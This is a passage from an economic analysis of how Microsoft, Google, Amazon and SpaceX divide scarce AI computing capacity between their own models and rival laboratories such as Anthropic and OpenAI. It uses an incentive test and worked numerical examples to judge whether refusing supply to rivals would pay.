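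In April 2026 Hood named the same competing uses, along with the replacement of old servers, but did not rank them. She expected Microsoft's own products and Azure's customers to keep competing for capacity, and the shortage to last at least through 2026, according to Microsoft's April transcript (2026). In July she said that engineers had gotten more work out of existing chips and that Azure had quickly sold the extra capacity. By October some of the freed capacity was going to Foundry, Azure's service for using AI models from Microsoft and other firms. Demand still exceeded supply, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports.

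Azure's growth rate rose from 39% in the last quarter of 2025 to 40%, 43% and then 48% in the next three quarters, so it is hard to argue that Microsoft was depriving its cloud customers as a group of the capacity they needed. But total growth is only a rough measure of how those customers fared, because Azure's figures include revenue from GitHub Copilot, one of the products that had been getting capacity ahead of them. Hood said that heavier use of GitHub Copilot had helped Azure's result for April to June.

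### Profit or rivalry

Microsoft may follow Hood's order of priority only because it earns more from a chip that runs Copilot than from one it rents out. Or it may also benefit from making Copilot's competitors wait.

Most of the public evidence is consistent with the simpler explanation. The order puts every Azure customer behind Copilot, including carmakers and airlines that sell no AI models. Nadella said on the January call that Microsoft was not trying to maximise just one of its businesses. While chips were scarce, he wanted to divide them to bring in the most valuable customers over the long run.

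Microsoft also makes money from its rivals. It sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic through Foundry and uses both companies' models in Copilot. In the year to June 2026, just over 10% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue came from frontier model companies. That is a little over $21 billion, or about a fifth of Azure's revenue if they spent all of it there. In the last quarter of that year, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, which has its own contracts for Azure capacity.

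GitHub Copilot fits the profit explanation less well, because Microsoft gave it priority for months while it was reducing the company's margins. In April Hood told investors that growing use of GitHub Copilot was lowering the profit margin of Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft did not start charging for it by usage until June.

That could still have been a sensible investment in future customers, as Nadella argued, but some of those customers would otherwise have chosen a rival. For example, a programmer might pay for GitHub Copilot for ten years but would have used Anthropic's Claude if Copilot had been slow. In the incentive test, Microsoft's profit from that programmer belongs in *aM*, the gain from winning a rival's customers. If the programmer would otherwise have used no assistant, the profit belongs in *V*, the value of the chips in Microsoft's own use. Nadella's account of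 long-run value covers both, so it does not rule out winning customers from rivals as part of the motive.

As with any computing supplier, the most useful evidence would be how long rivals waited for chips compared with similar customers that build no models. For Azure, investigators could compare a start-up that has its own coding assistant with a bank that asks for the same number of chips in the same month, in the same region and for the same length of contract. The start-up might wait longer because it is more likely to default, so investigators would need many pairs, with details of price, prepayment and credit.

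Investigators would also want Microsoft's estimates of what a chip earns in Copilot and in Azure. If managers moved chips to Copilot even though they expected to earn more by renting them out, investigators would then check how much of Copilot's forecast revenue managers expected to win from named competitors.

Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Microsoft's capital spending between July and September 2026 was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood said that some of the computing capacity Microsoft was getting from other companies would arrive late, which left Microsoft with less capacity to divide in the meantime than it had expected. If Copilot's competitors lost more than other Azure customers of similar size, that would be evidence that rivalry influenced how Microsoft divided its capacity.

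None of this information is public, although authorities in Britain and the EU have opened inquiries into Azure and could ask for it. In October 2026 Microsoft reported Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time. But it also put Azure and its Microsoft 365 cloud products into one reporting division (陆 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*), so investors can no longer compare the operating margin of the division that sold Microsoft 365 Copilot (60% at the end of 2025) with that of the division that contained Azure (42%). That comparison was of little use for understanding how Microsoft allocated chips, because the first figure mostly reflected ordinary office software.

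Microsoft's internal priority is well established on the public record because its chief financial officer described it. Nobody has shown that Microsoft treats Copilot's competitors worse than its other cloud customers.

### How OpenAI's exclusive tie to Azure ended

While OpenAI had to use Azure as its exclusive provider, it could not turn to another provider when chips ran short. By October 2024, OpenAI's leaders were saying that Microsoft was not supplying servers fast enough, according to a report in The Information that the FTC staff cite.

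Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. It extended Microsoft's exclusive Azure rights and its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property to dates between 2030 and 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to the summary in BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The contract also defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that matches people across most tasks. In Microsoft's transcript of that month's earnings call, Nadella said the new agreement made the company's rights more certain in relation to that definition. He did not expect anyone to reach AGI as the contract defined it "anytime soon".

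Those terms lasted about six months. In April 2026 Nadella told analysts that Microsoft would have royalty-free access to OpenAI's frontier models until 2032. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 but would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. By October 2026 OpenAI was also on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

During the same period, Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI. By July it had announced more than a dozen of its own MAI models, including its first reasoning model. Nadella said one of them matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. He told investors Microsoft was building its products so that "every model is substitutable". Microsoft also has free use of OpenAI's technology until 2032. With that access and its own models as substitutes, it gives up less when OpenAI also sells through other clouds.

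Nadella said the April changes were made because both companies had grown and customers wanted a choice of models. The chip shortage gave both companies further reasons. OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier could deliver quickly, and it could not easily sell to businesses that preferred Amazon's or Google's cloud.

As OpenAI's only supplier, Microsoft would have had to keep building more capacity for a single customer. OpenAI already accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of the $625 billion in future business that Microsoft had under contract at the end of 2025. Analysts repeatedly asked whether it was safe to rely so much on one company. In October 2025, Nadella had said that he did not want to build data centres for an AI company as if Microsoft were merely its host, and that he preferred capacity any customer or product could use.

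The revenue share also made exclusivity less valuable to Microsoft. Suppose, as an invented example, that businesses on other clouds would spend $100 million a year on OpenAI's models there, and that Microsoft receives 10% of OpenAI's revenue wherever it is earned. If OpenAI sells only through Azure, $30 million of that spending moves to Azure and the rest goes to other products. Microsoft earns $9 million from hosting and $3 million from its revenue share, or $12 million in total. If OpenAI can sell everywhere, Microsoft receives $10 million without using any Azure chips. Exclusivity is slightly better for Microsoft as long as Azure has spare chips.

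When Azure is full, the new customers displace others who would have brought in about the same $9 million. Exclusivity then adds only the $3 million from the revenue share, compared with $10 million if OpenAI sells everywhere. A shortage can therefore turn exclusivity from a modest advantage for Microsoft into a disadvantage.

Microsoft also has less to gain from making OpenAI wait for capacity now that OpenAI has new suppliers. This only partly protects OpenAI, because Amazon and Google, which are among them, also build competing models and need capacity for their own products.

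## Google, Amazon and Anthropic: a laboratory that rents from its competitors

Google and Amazon sell computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it and build models that compete with its Claude models. Google is the closer rival, because businesses use Gemini and Claude for many of the same jobs. It also designs the TPU, a chip that runs both Gemini and Claude.

### DeepMind's first claim

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, described how Google divides its computing capacity in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published on the *Big Technology Podcast* on 20 October 2026. He said that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has first claim for its research and frontier models, and that Google then plans for its other businesses, including the cloud. Pichai called this "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google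 Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes him as saying that having enough computing power to invest in the frontier was "non-negotiable".

Some investors would prefer Google to rent out more TPUs at high prices and leave building the most expensive models to others. Pichai's answer, as 龙玥 summarises it in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, is that a company at the frontier sees new abilities early and can prepare for them, and that a better model helps its engineers build the next one. In the four weeks after Google gave its own developers Gemini 4 Argon, they undid about a third fewer of their code changes. Google would get these benefits to its own work even if Anthropic did not exist, so in the incentive test they belong in *V*, the value of the chips in the supplier's own use.

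EconoTimes notes that Pichai did not estimate the lost revenue, the capacity that goes to research or the number of cloud customers affected, so it is unclear how much the policy affects outsiders. DeepMind might take a tenth of Google's new chips or more than half. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it grew by 103%, to about $31 billion, with help from TPU sales, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI*. Since its cloud revenue has just doubled, Google probably isn't renting out less computing power than before. 龙玥 concludes that Google is systematically shrinking the amount it rents out, but Pichai's quoted words do not go that far.

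The timing of Google's decisions also makes any preference hard to see from outside. Pichai said that Google's current computing power reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. Google therefore makes much of the choice between Gemini and outside customers two or three years ahead, when it decides how much to build. If a laboratory asks for chips in 2026, Google may truthfully answer that none are left. To find out whether rivalry had affected the decision, an investigator would need Google's plans from 2024 more than its emails about the request.

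Pichai had been more specific in July, when Alphabet reported its second-quarter results (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). He said that Google first sets aside the chips it needs for frontier development, and that for most cloud customers it then uses its chips "mainly for serving our models". For customers who want the chips themselves, Google increasingly looks for ways to put TPUs in those customers' data centres or in other companies'. One example is a project with the investment firm Blackstone.

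This matters more to rivals than the October statement. A bank that uses Gemini through Google Cloud and a laboratory that rents TPUs to run its own model are both cloud customers, but Google would rather use its data centres for the bank, perhaps simply because it earns more from a chip that runs Gemini than from one it rents out. The rule also covers a drug company that wants TPUs to train a protein model, so on its face it is internal priority rather than foreclosure. But AI developers are the customers most likely to want very large numbers of chips for their own models, so the rule probably affects Google's competitors more than it affects banks.

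### Rationing Gemini

On 28 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of Gemini because it could not provide as much computing capacity as Meta wanted (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). The limits also affected several other Google clients, though Meta was hit particularly hard. Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. Both companies declined to comment, so Google has not confirmed that a lack of capacity was the reason.

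Meta competes with Google in AI models and advertising, but it may have suffered most only because it asked for the most computing. Suppose Google limited every client to 1,000 units of computing a day. A client that wanted 900 would be unaffected, while one that wanted 3,000 would lose two thirds of its order. To find unequal treatment, an investigator would have to show that Google cut Meta's order by more than it would have cut a retailer's order of the same size.

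Google also had little to gain from hurting Meta by limiting its use of Gemini. Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful posts and scams because it worked better than Meta's own Llama models. If Facebook's moderation software has less computing power, few people are likely to leave Facebook for a Google product, so *a*, the share of lost customers who move to the supplier, would be close to zero. Meta has also increasingly been moving this work to Muse Spark, its new internal model. By limiting Gemini, Google gave up revenue and gave a competitor another reason to improve its own technology.

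Google had also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX at the time, and Pichai said in October that Google had leased short-term capacity over the preceding year to help some customers. Google would not have needed this capacity if it had idle chips, so the limits on Meta look like the result of a real shortage. However, nobody outside Google knows how it decided who would get less.

### Selling TPUs to competitors

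Google could refuse to sell its TPU chips to rivals, but it has agreed to supply Anthropic with them in very large quantities. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reports of a deal for up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. OpenAI plans to buy TPUs too, and Oracle, which competes with Google Cloud, is offering them to its own customers.

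These sales make more sense if Google is short of buildings and electricity as well as chips. A TPU in someone else's data centre earns money for Google without using its floor space or power. But Google can't install that chip for itself, so the sales take little computing capacity from DeepMind only as long as Google can get chips faster than places to put them. Google also wants to win customers from Nvidia, especially large AI developers.

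Google has begun to guarantee other companies' leases on data centres it does not own, to make such sales possible. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments if the tenants stop paying, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier.

A hypothetical example shows why a chip seller would guarantee a customer's rent. A young company wants to lease a data centre for ten years at $100 million a year and fill it with Google's TPUs. The bank doubts that the company will last ten years, so it won't lend the developer the money to build. Google promises to pay the rent if the tenant cannot. The bank then lends, the developer builds, and Google sells the chips. Google pays nothing for the guarantee unless the tenant fails, in which case it could owe up to $1 billion.

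A guarantee therefore gives Google a reason to want the tenant to survive. If the tenant is a rival laboratory, or a company that rents mainly to one, harming that laboratory makes it more likely that Google will have to pay. This incentive is weaker when Google cannot get enough of its own chips, because if the tenant failed and Google could take over the building, it would gain a working data centre full of them.

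### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

That figure comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October and later amended. Reports based on the prospectus differ widely on how much Anthropic had committed to spend on computing. The main ones are *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn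 of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Total | Reported by | Version of the filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Amended | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | Original | $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
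| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Original | Computing commitments as a whole |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Amended | Computing commitments as a whole |

Forlini also mentions up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX and $125.2 billion for data centres that Anthropic will lease for itself. Adding both to Forlini's total gives between $788 billion and $813 billion, which is probably why Mowshowitz arrived at about $800 billion. The $895.4 billion in the amended filing is the most recent figure for Anthropic's overall commitments and the best one to use. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it would take 40 years to spend $895.4 billion, so it is planning to use far more computing power than it does now.

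The smallest total is the most useful for judging who has power over Anthropic, because the amended filing divides it by supplier. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. The amount for Google is about what all of Google Cloud earns in a year at its current pace. That amount understates how much Anthropic depends on Google's technology if some of the TPUs reach Anthropic through Broadcom.

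Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean points out that it pays only as the suppliers deliver. By themselves, these terms penalize a supplier for late delivery but not for poor service, the other main way to harm a customer. Suppose Anthropic owes Google $900 million for three months of computing. If Google delivers the chips a month late, it has to wait for $300 million or loses it. Unless the contract also includes penalties for poor service, Google still gets the full $900 million if it delivers on time but answers Anthropic's engineers slowly when something breaks, even if Anthropic gives up and moves the work to Amazon.

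### What the suppliers can learn

In its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Six days earlier, Pichai had confirmed that Google does this as a general policy, though he did not mention Anthropic. Anthropic also warned that suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs, and that this "could inform their competitive strategies". Both warnings are risk disclosures about what could happen, not accusations that Google or Amazon has done it.

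The long wait for new capacity makes it hard for Anthropic to keep its plans private. According to EconoTimes, Google Cloud plans its capacity using forecasts, signs of customer demand and existing commitments. A laboratory that wants a large block of chips in the spring of 2028 has to say so in 2026, and the size and date of the order give its supplier clues that other competitors lack about when it will train its next model and how big that model might be.

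Google needs some of this information to build the right number of data centres, so a rule against collecting it would make the shortage worse. The information becomes a problem if the people who plan Gemini can see it, but no public evidence shows that they have seen it.

There is also no documented case of Google or Amazon giving Anthropic later deliveries, worse service or higher prices than a similar customer that builds no models. Investigators could look for one by comparing the delivery dates in each customer's contract with the dates working chips arrived.

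### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic has tried to make sure that no single supplier can halt its operations. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, so it has already done much of the work of adapting its code to different chips.

Anthropic has also built software that decides which work runs on which chips in which cloud, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". Forlini reports that the software took years of investment and that Anthropic credits it with lowering costs and reducing its dependence on any one supplier. If Google delivered fewer TPUs than expected in March, Anthropic could move some of the requests from Claude's users to Trainium and keep the TPUs for training. Requests are easier to move because each one takes seconds or minutes. A training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, and moving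 it halfway through would be slow and risky.

The software lets Anthropic use other suppliers' chips, but only if those suppliers have some to spare. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, almost as much as its entire computing bill for the previous quarter. Rijo reports that this spending turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic found the capacity, but a laboratory with less money might have had to turn customers away. Even Anthropic could not absorb that cost every quarter without raising prices or finding more investors.

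The third defence is to stop renting from competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease computing capacity from other companies, which will find the land and power and manage the buildings. It began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026. The rent totals $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. Anthropic expects the plan to make up a growing share of its computing spending.

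Running its own data centres would protect Anthropic from a cloud company that gives its own teams the next free one. Google and Amazon would also learn less about Anthropic's day-to-day use, because they would no longer run the machines. But Anthropic would still need chips, and if it filled the data centres with TPUs, it would depend on Google for their design and for improvements to the software that runs on them.

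Independence is also expensive, and Anthropic's competitors are among the companies offering to help finance it. Forlini lists up to $42 billion in infrastructure financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's loans carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Some of its electricity contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic can afford much of this, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. But if demand for Claude fell, it would be stuck with commitments that a customer renting by the month could drop.

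### Google as supplier, shareholder and rival

Under the incentive test, refusing to supply a rival is profitable when *aM + V > U + sP*. The terms for Google and Anthropic are as follows.

| Term | What it means here | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Share of the customers lost by Claude who choose Gemini | Not public, but Gemini is a close substitute |
| *M* | Google's profit if it won all of those customers | Not public |
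| *V* | Value of the freed chips in Google's own use | High, since Google gives up cloud revenue to keep chips for research |
| *U* | Google's lost profit on the sale | Its margin on a minimum of $121.3 billion, if it refused everything |
| *s* | Google's share of Anthropic | 13.4% |
| *P* | Anthropic's lost profit | Depends on how quickly it can find other chips |

In a shortage, *V* is at least as large as *U* for the last few chips Google allocates, because otherwise Pichai would have no reason to keep them from paying customers. Google then has an additional reason to refuse Anthropic in particular only if *aM* is larger than *sP*.

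Suppose that a refusal causes Anthropic to lose customers who would have brought it $10 billion in profit over the years, and that each of them would be equally profitable for Google. Google loses $1.34 billion through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic. If a tenth of the customers switch to Gemini, Google gains $1 billion, which is less than it loses. If a fifth switch, it gains $2 billion and comes out ahead. Google profits from the refusal only if the share of customers who switch is larger than its stake of 13.4%.

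That threshold is low for a close rival. Even if three quarters of Claude's lost customers went to OpenAI, the remaining quarter would be more than enough if they chose Gemini. The fees Google earns from selling Claude through its own cloud raise the threshold. If Google would have earned $500 million from these customers, it would need 18.4% of them to switch to Gemini. Google's shares in Anthropic reduce its incentive to favor its own models, but they are probably not large enough to remove it during a shortage.

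Google's funding of Anthropic complicates this. According to Rijo's report on the prospectus exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic's revenue depends partly on how many chips it has, and Google supplies many of them. If Google delivered chips late and Anthropic missed a target as a result, Google might also be able to withhold funding. A careful contract would excuse Anthropic in that case, and there is no sign that Google has tried to withhold funding this way.

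Google also has strong reasons to keep supplying Anthropic. Refusing to deliver what it has promised would breach its contract, and OpenAI and every other potential TPU buyer would notice. Google's offer of $20 billion to finance Anthropic's infrastructure is also hard to reconcile with a wish to deprive it of computing power.

The incentive is therefore strongest for capacity that no contract covers. If Anthropic launched a popular model and asked Google for 50,000 more TPUs within a month, Google would have no obligation to provide them. It could use them for Gemini instead, and might win some of the customers whom Anthropic couldn't serve.

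### Amazon's double role

Amazon is in a similar position on paper, since it has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with Trainium chips. InterCapital describes the companies' supply agreement as worth more than $100 billion over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon also has its own Nova models, and sells Claude and OpenAI's models to businesses through its cloud.

Rijo reports from the exhibits that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, but Lichtenberg puts it at 14.6% after the listing. The two figures may count shares differently. If a customer is worth as much to Amazon as to Anthropic, refusing Anthropic capacity during a shortage would be profitable for Amazon only if more than roughly 12% to 15% of the customers Claude lost chose Nova. This seems less likely than in Google's case, because a business that wants a comparable replacement for Claude can choose OpenAI or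 Google before it considers Nova.

Selling OpenAI's models makes Amazon less dependent on Claude, though. Suppose Amazon earns $4 in hosting and fees from each business that uses Claude on its cloud, and 100 of them stop. Ten switch to Nova, which earns Amazon $10 from each, and the other 90 leave for other clouds. Amazon loses $400 and gains $100, for a net loss of $300. If Amazon also sells OpenAI's models, and 30 of those 90 businesses choose them instead of leaving, at the same $4 each, Amazon gains another $120 and its net loss falls to $180. Amazon still has no reason to drive customers away from Claude, but it loses less if they stop using it.

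The same change gives Amazon less reason to favour Nova. Amazon can earn money from whichever model a business prefers, as long as the business stays on its cloud, and it loses that money if poor service for Claude makes the customer move to Google. Amazon is also trying to establish Trainium as an alternative to Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic complained publicly about late deliveries, other developers would be less willing to rewrite their code for Trainium.

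No Amazon executive appears to have described an order of priority as clearly as Pichai or Microsoft's Amy Hood. The closest is a remark attributed to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz said on a podcast that Jassy had told him cloud capacity was sold out until 2028. 龙玥 reports that Pichai thought this was reasonable when Kantrowitz repeated it to him. If it is true of Amazon, any extra chips Anthropic wants before 2028 will have to come from capacity Amazon has already promised to someone else or is keeping for itself.

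## SpaceX: renting computing power to its own model's rivals

Elon Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, acquiring the Grok models and Colossus, a group of data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. In May it agreed to rent part of Colossus to Anthropic, which Musk had called "evil" three months earlier (Roytburg, 2026). In June it disclosed a similar contract with Google. Both companies' models compete with Grok. SpaceX has rented hundreds of thousands of chips to these rivals, whereas Microsoft and Google put their own models first when chips run short.

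### Why Colossus had room

The oldest site, Colossus 1, holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Grok had too few paying users to use them all. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed in May, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold a year. It had therefore been limiting how much customers could use Claude.

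Colossus 1 was also hard to use for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to link the site to two others more than 10 miles away. The network was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of chips. These faults are serious for training, because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so one slow chip or connection can hold up the rest. They matter less for inference, because a small group of chips can answer a user's question without waiting for the rest of the site. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

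The technical problems explain only some of SpaceX's rentals. Anthropic also rented chips in Colossus 2, the newer site where SpaceX was training Grok 5, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. SpaceX could presumably have used those chips for Grok, so renting them out is better evidence that it preferred the rental income to using the chips itself.

### What each document says

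SpaceX did not file the contracts with its prospectus, so outsiders have relied on the two companies' descriptions and Musk's posts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these accounts.

| Document | Price | Length | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's listing document, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month | Through May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| Musk's posts, late May | Not given | 180 days | 90 days' notice "thereafter" |
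| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion a month | Through May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one contract and March 2027 on the other |

Musk wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. This is compatible with the filings, because the contracts set a price for three years but let either side leave much sooner. Musk may have meant three months plus 90 days' notice, which is about 180 days, although the posts put the notice period after the 180 days. Under the June terms, either company could have left by early November 2026. Under the October terms, the earliest exit dates are early April 2027 for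 one contract and the end of May for the other.

SpaceX asked for the short term, according to Musk, and it soon helped the company answer a question from the US securities regulator. The regulator asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing the contracts, as a company must if its business depends substantially on them. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models.

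The possible total was about $45 billion in May. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, by 龙, describes a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that put it at up to $84.5 billion, and in October the maximum rose to $120.5 billion. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, it would owe at most $18.6 billion for the six months from December 2026, on top of what it had already paid.

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since June. Its report for July to September says a "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic.

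Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, and neither side can give notice until after 31 December 2026, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). The New York Times later put the rent at roughly $800 million, but the higher figure comes from SpaceX's filing. Google gets about 110,000 chips, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At the higher figure, Google pays about $8,400 a month for each chip, compared with about $3,800 for Anthropic under the June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, so the difference does not show that SpaceX favoured Anthropic.

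### Taking the chips back

Soon after the Anthropic deal became public, Musk compared it to SpaceX launching competitors' satellites on fair terms. But he added in the same post that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post.

No known public document contains such a clause. Roytburg notes that the press release did not mention it and that it is unclear whether the contract does. NDTV wrote that the contract "allegedly includes" a "Humanity Clause", but the wording it gave is the same as in Musk's post. Both companies' prospectuses, in describing how the contracts can end, mention only the initial periods and the 90 days' notice.

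Musk did not say who would decide that Claude had harmed humanity. Willison presumes that Musk would, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. If so, the head of a competing developer would be judging Claude, and he would stand to gain from finding it harmful. That conflict of interest is a separate problem from whether any supplier should judge a customer's safety.

Once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can give notice for any reason or none, so it will not need a humanity clause to get its chips back. Such a clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner or cut Anthropic off without notice.

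Musk has also given a more ordinary reason for wanting the chips back. In one of the late-May posts, he wrote that SpaceX might need them "if compute gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. In its listing document, SpaceX also keeps open the option of putting its own work first through "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives", according to a passage quoted in Westfield's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

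Musk promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" in May, and in July wrote "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). These assurances have some value, but Musk can go back on them more easily than SpaceX can break a contract. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and thought the main risk was that Musk would change his mind.

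### Cuts to SpaceX's own AI projects

By November SpaceX was shrinking some of its own AI work. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report in which three people familiar with the matter said Musk had told staff that the company was falling behind, and that the money each chip earned mattered, not models' test scores. In August Musk had briefly renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

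SpaceX closed its AI companions project in September. In November it broke up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates pictures and video, and left a skeleton crew to maintain it. It also moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a tool for automating office work, to Grok's core features. SpaceX was therefore concentrating on its main model as well as cutting back. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that Musk had insisted in May that the company would "never give up" on Grok.

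Revenue from SpaceX's AI division rose from $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to ZURB, to $7.56 billion in the third. That was 52% of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.58 billion, and the division overtook Starlink, the satellite internet service, for the first time. The division's revenue comes from Grok and the social network X as well as from renting out chips, although *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) concludes that chip rental alone brings in more than half of SpaceX's money. Anthropic's $5 billion was about two thirds of the division's revenue, and Google was not due to start paying until October. At the full rates in the filings, Anthropic and Google would together pay about $12 billion a quarter, more than 80% of SpaceX's total third-quarter revenue.

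The timing does not prove that rental income caused the cuts, because weak demand for Grok's side products could have led SpaceX both to close them and to look for tenants. But Musk's remarks about earnings per chip suggest that managers now compare what SpaceX's own projects earn with the rent the same chips could bring in, and that some projects earn less. The rental revenue also does not show that renting is profitable, since SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the same quarter, more than its entire revenue.

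### Grok against the rent

At the first full rate, Anthropic paid more in a month than Chkaiban thought Grok earned in a year. The main costs of running an existing data centre are electricity and staff, so most of that rent is profit to SpaceX, before counting what it has already spent on the chips. Grok would also win few of the customers that Claude lost. It had about 3% of web traffic to chatbots in the spring, against 65% for ChatGPT and 22% for Gemini, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026). Web traffic is a rough guide, since much of Anthropic's business comes from companies and programmers, but it suggests that *a*, the diversion ratio, is low.

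Suppose SpaceX ended both of Anthropic's contracts. The table below is in billions of dollars a month, and every amount except the $3.1 billion rent is hypothetical. If running the chips costs SpaceX $0.6 billion, it would lose $2.5 billion in profit by keeping them for Grok. *M*, the value to SpaceX if all the customers that Claude lost moved to Grok, is $2 billion. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, so *sP* is zero.

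| Invented case | Gain (*aM + V*) | Cost (*U*) | Does refusal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok gets the chips, and few customers switch: *a* = 0.03, *V* = 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.5 | No |
| A much stronger Grok gets the chips: *a* = 0.4, *V* = 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Another tenant gets the chips for 10% less, and few customers switch: *a* = 0.03, *V* = 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | No |
| Another tenant gets the chips for 10% less, and more customers switch: *a* = 0.2, *V* = 0 | 0.4 | 0.31 | Yes |

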